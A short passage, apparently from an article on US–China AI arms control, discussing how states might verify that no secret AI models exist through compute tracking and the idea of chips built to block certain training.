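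Proving that no secret model exists is harder still. Patell and Guest write that a country might have to let others track large amounts of computing power on its territory to rule out hidden data centres. They were writing about how China could check the United States, but the United States would need the same assurance about China.

Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce some of these limits, for example by blocking certain kinds of training. Patell and Guest report that the technology may take several more years to develop. The PLA would then have to trust that a chip did only what its designers claimed, which would be difficult if an American company had designed it.
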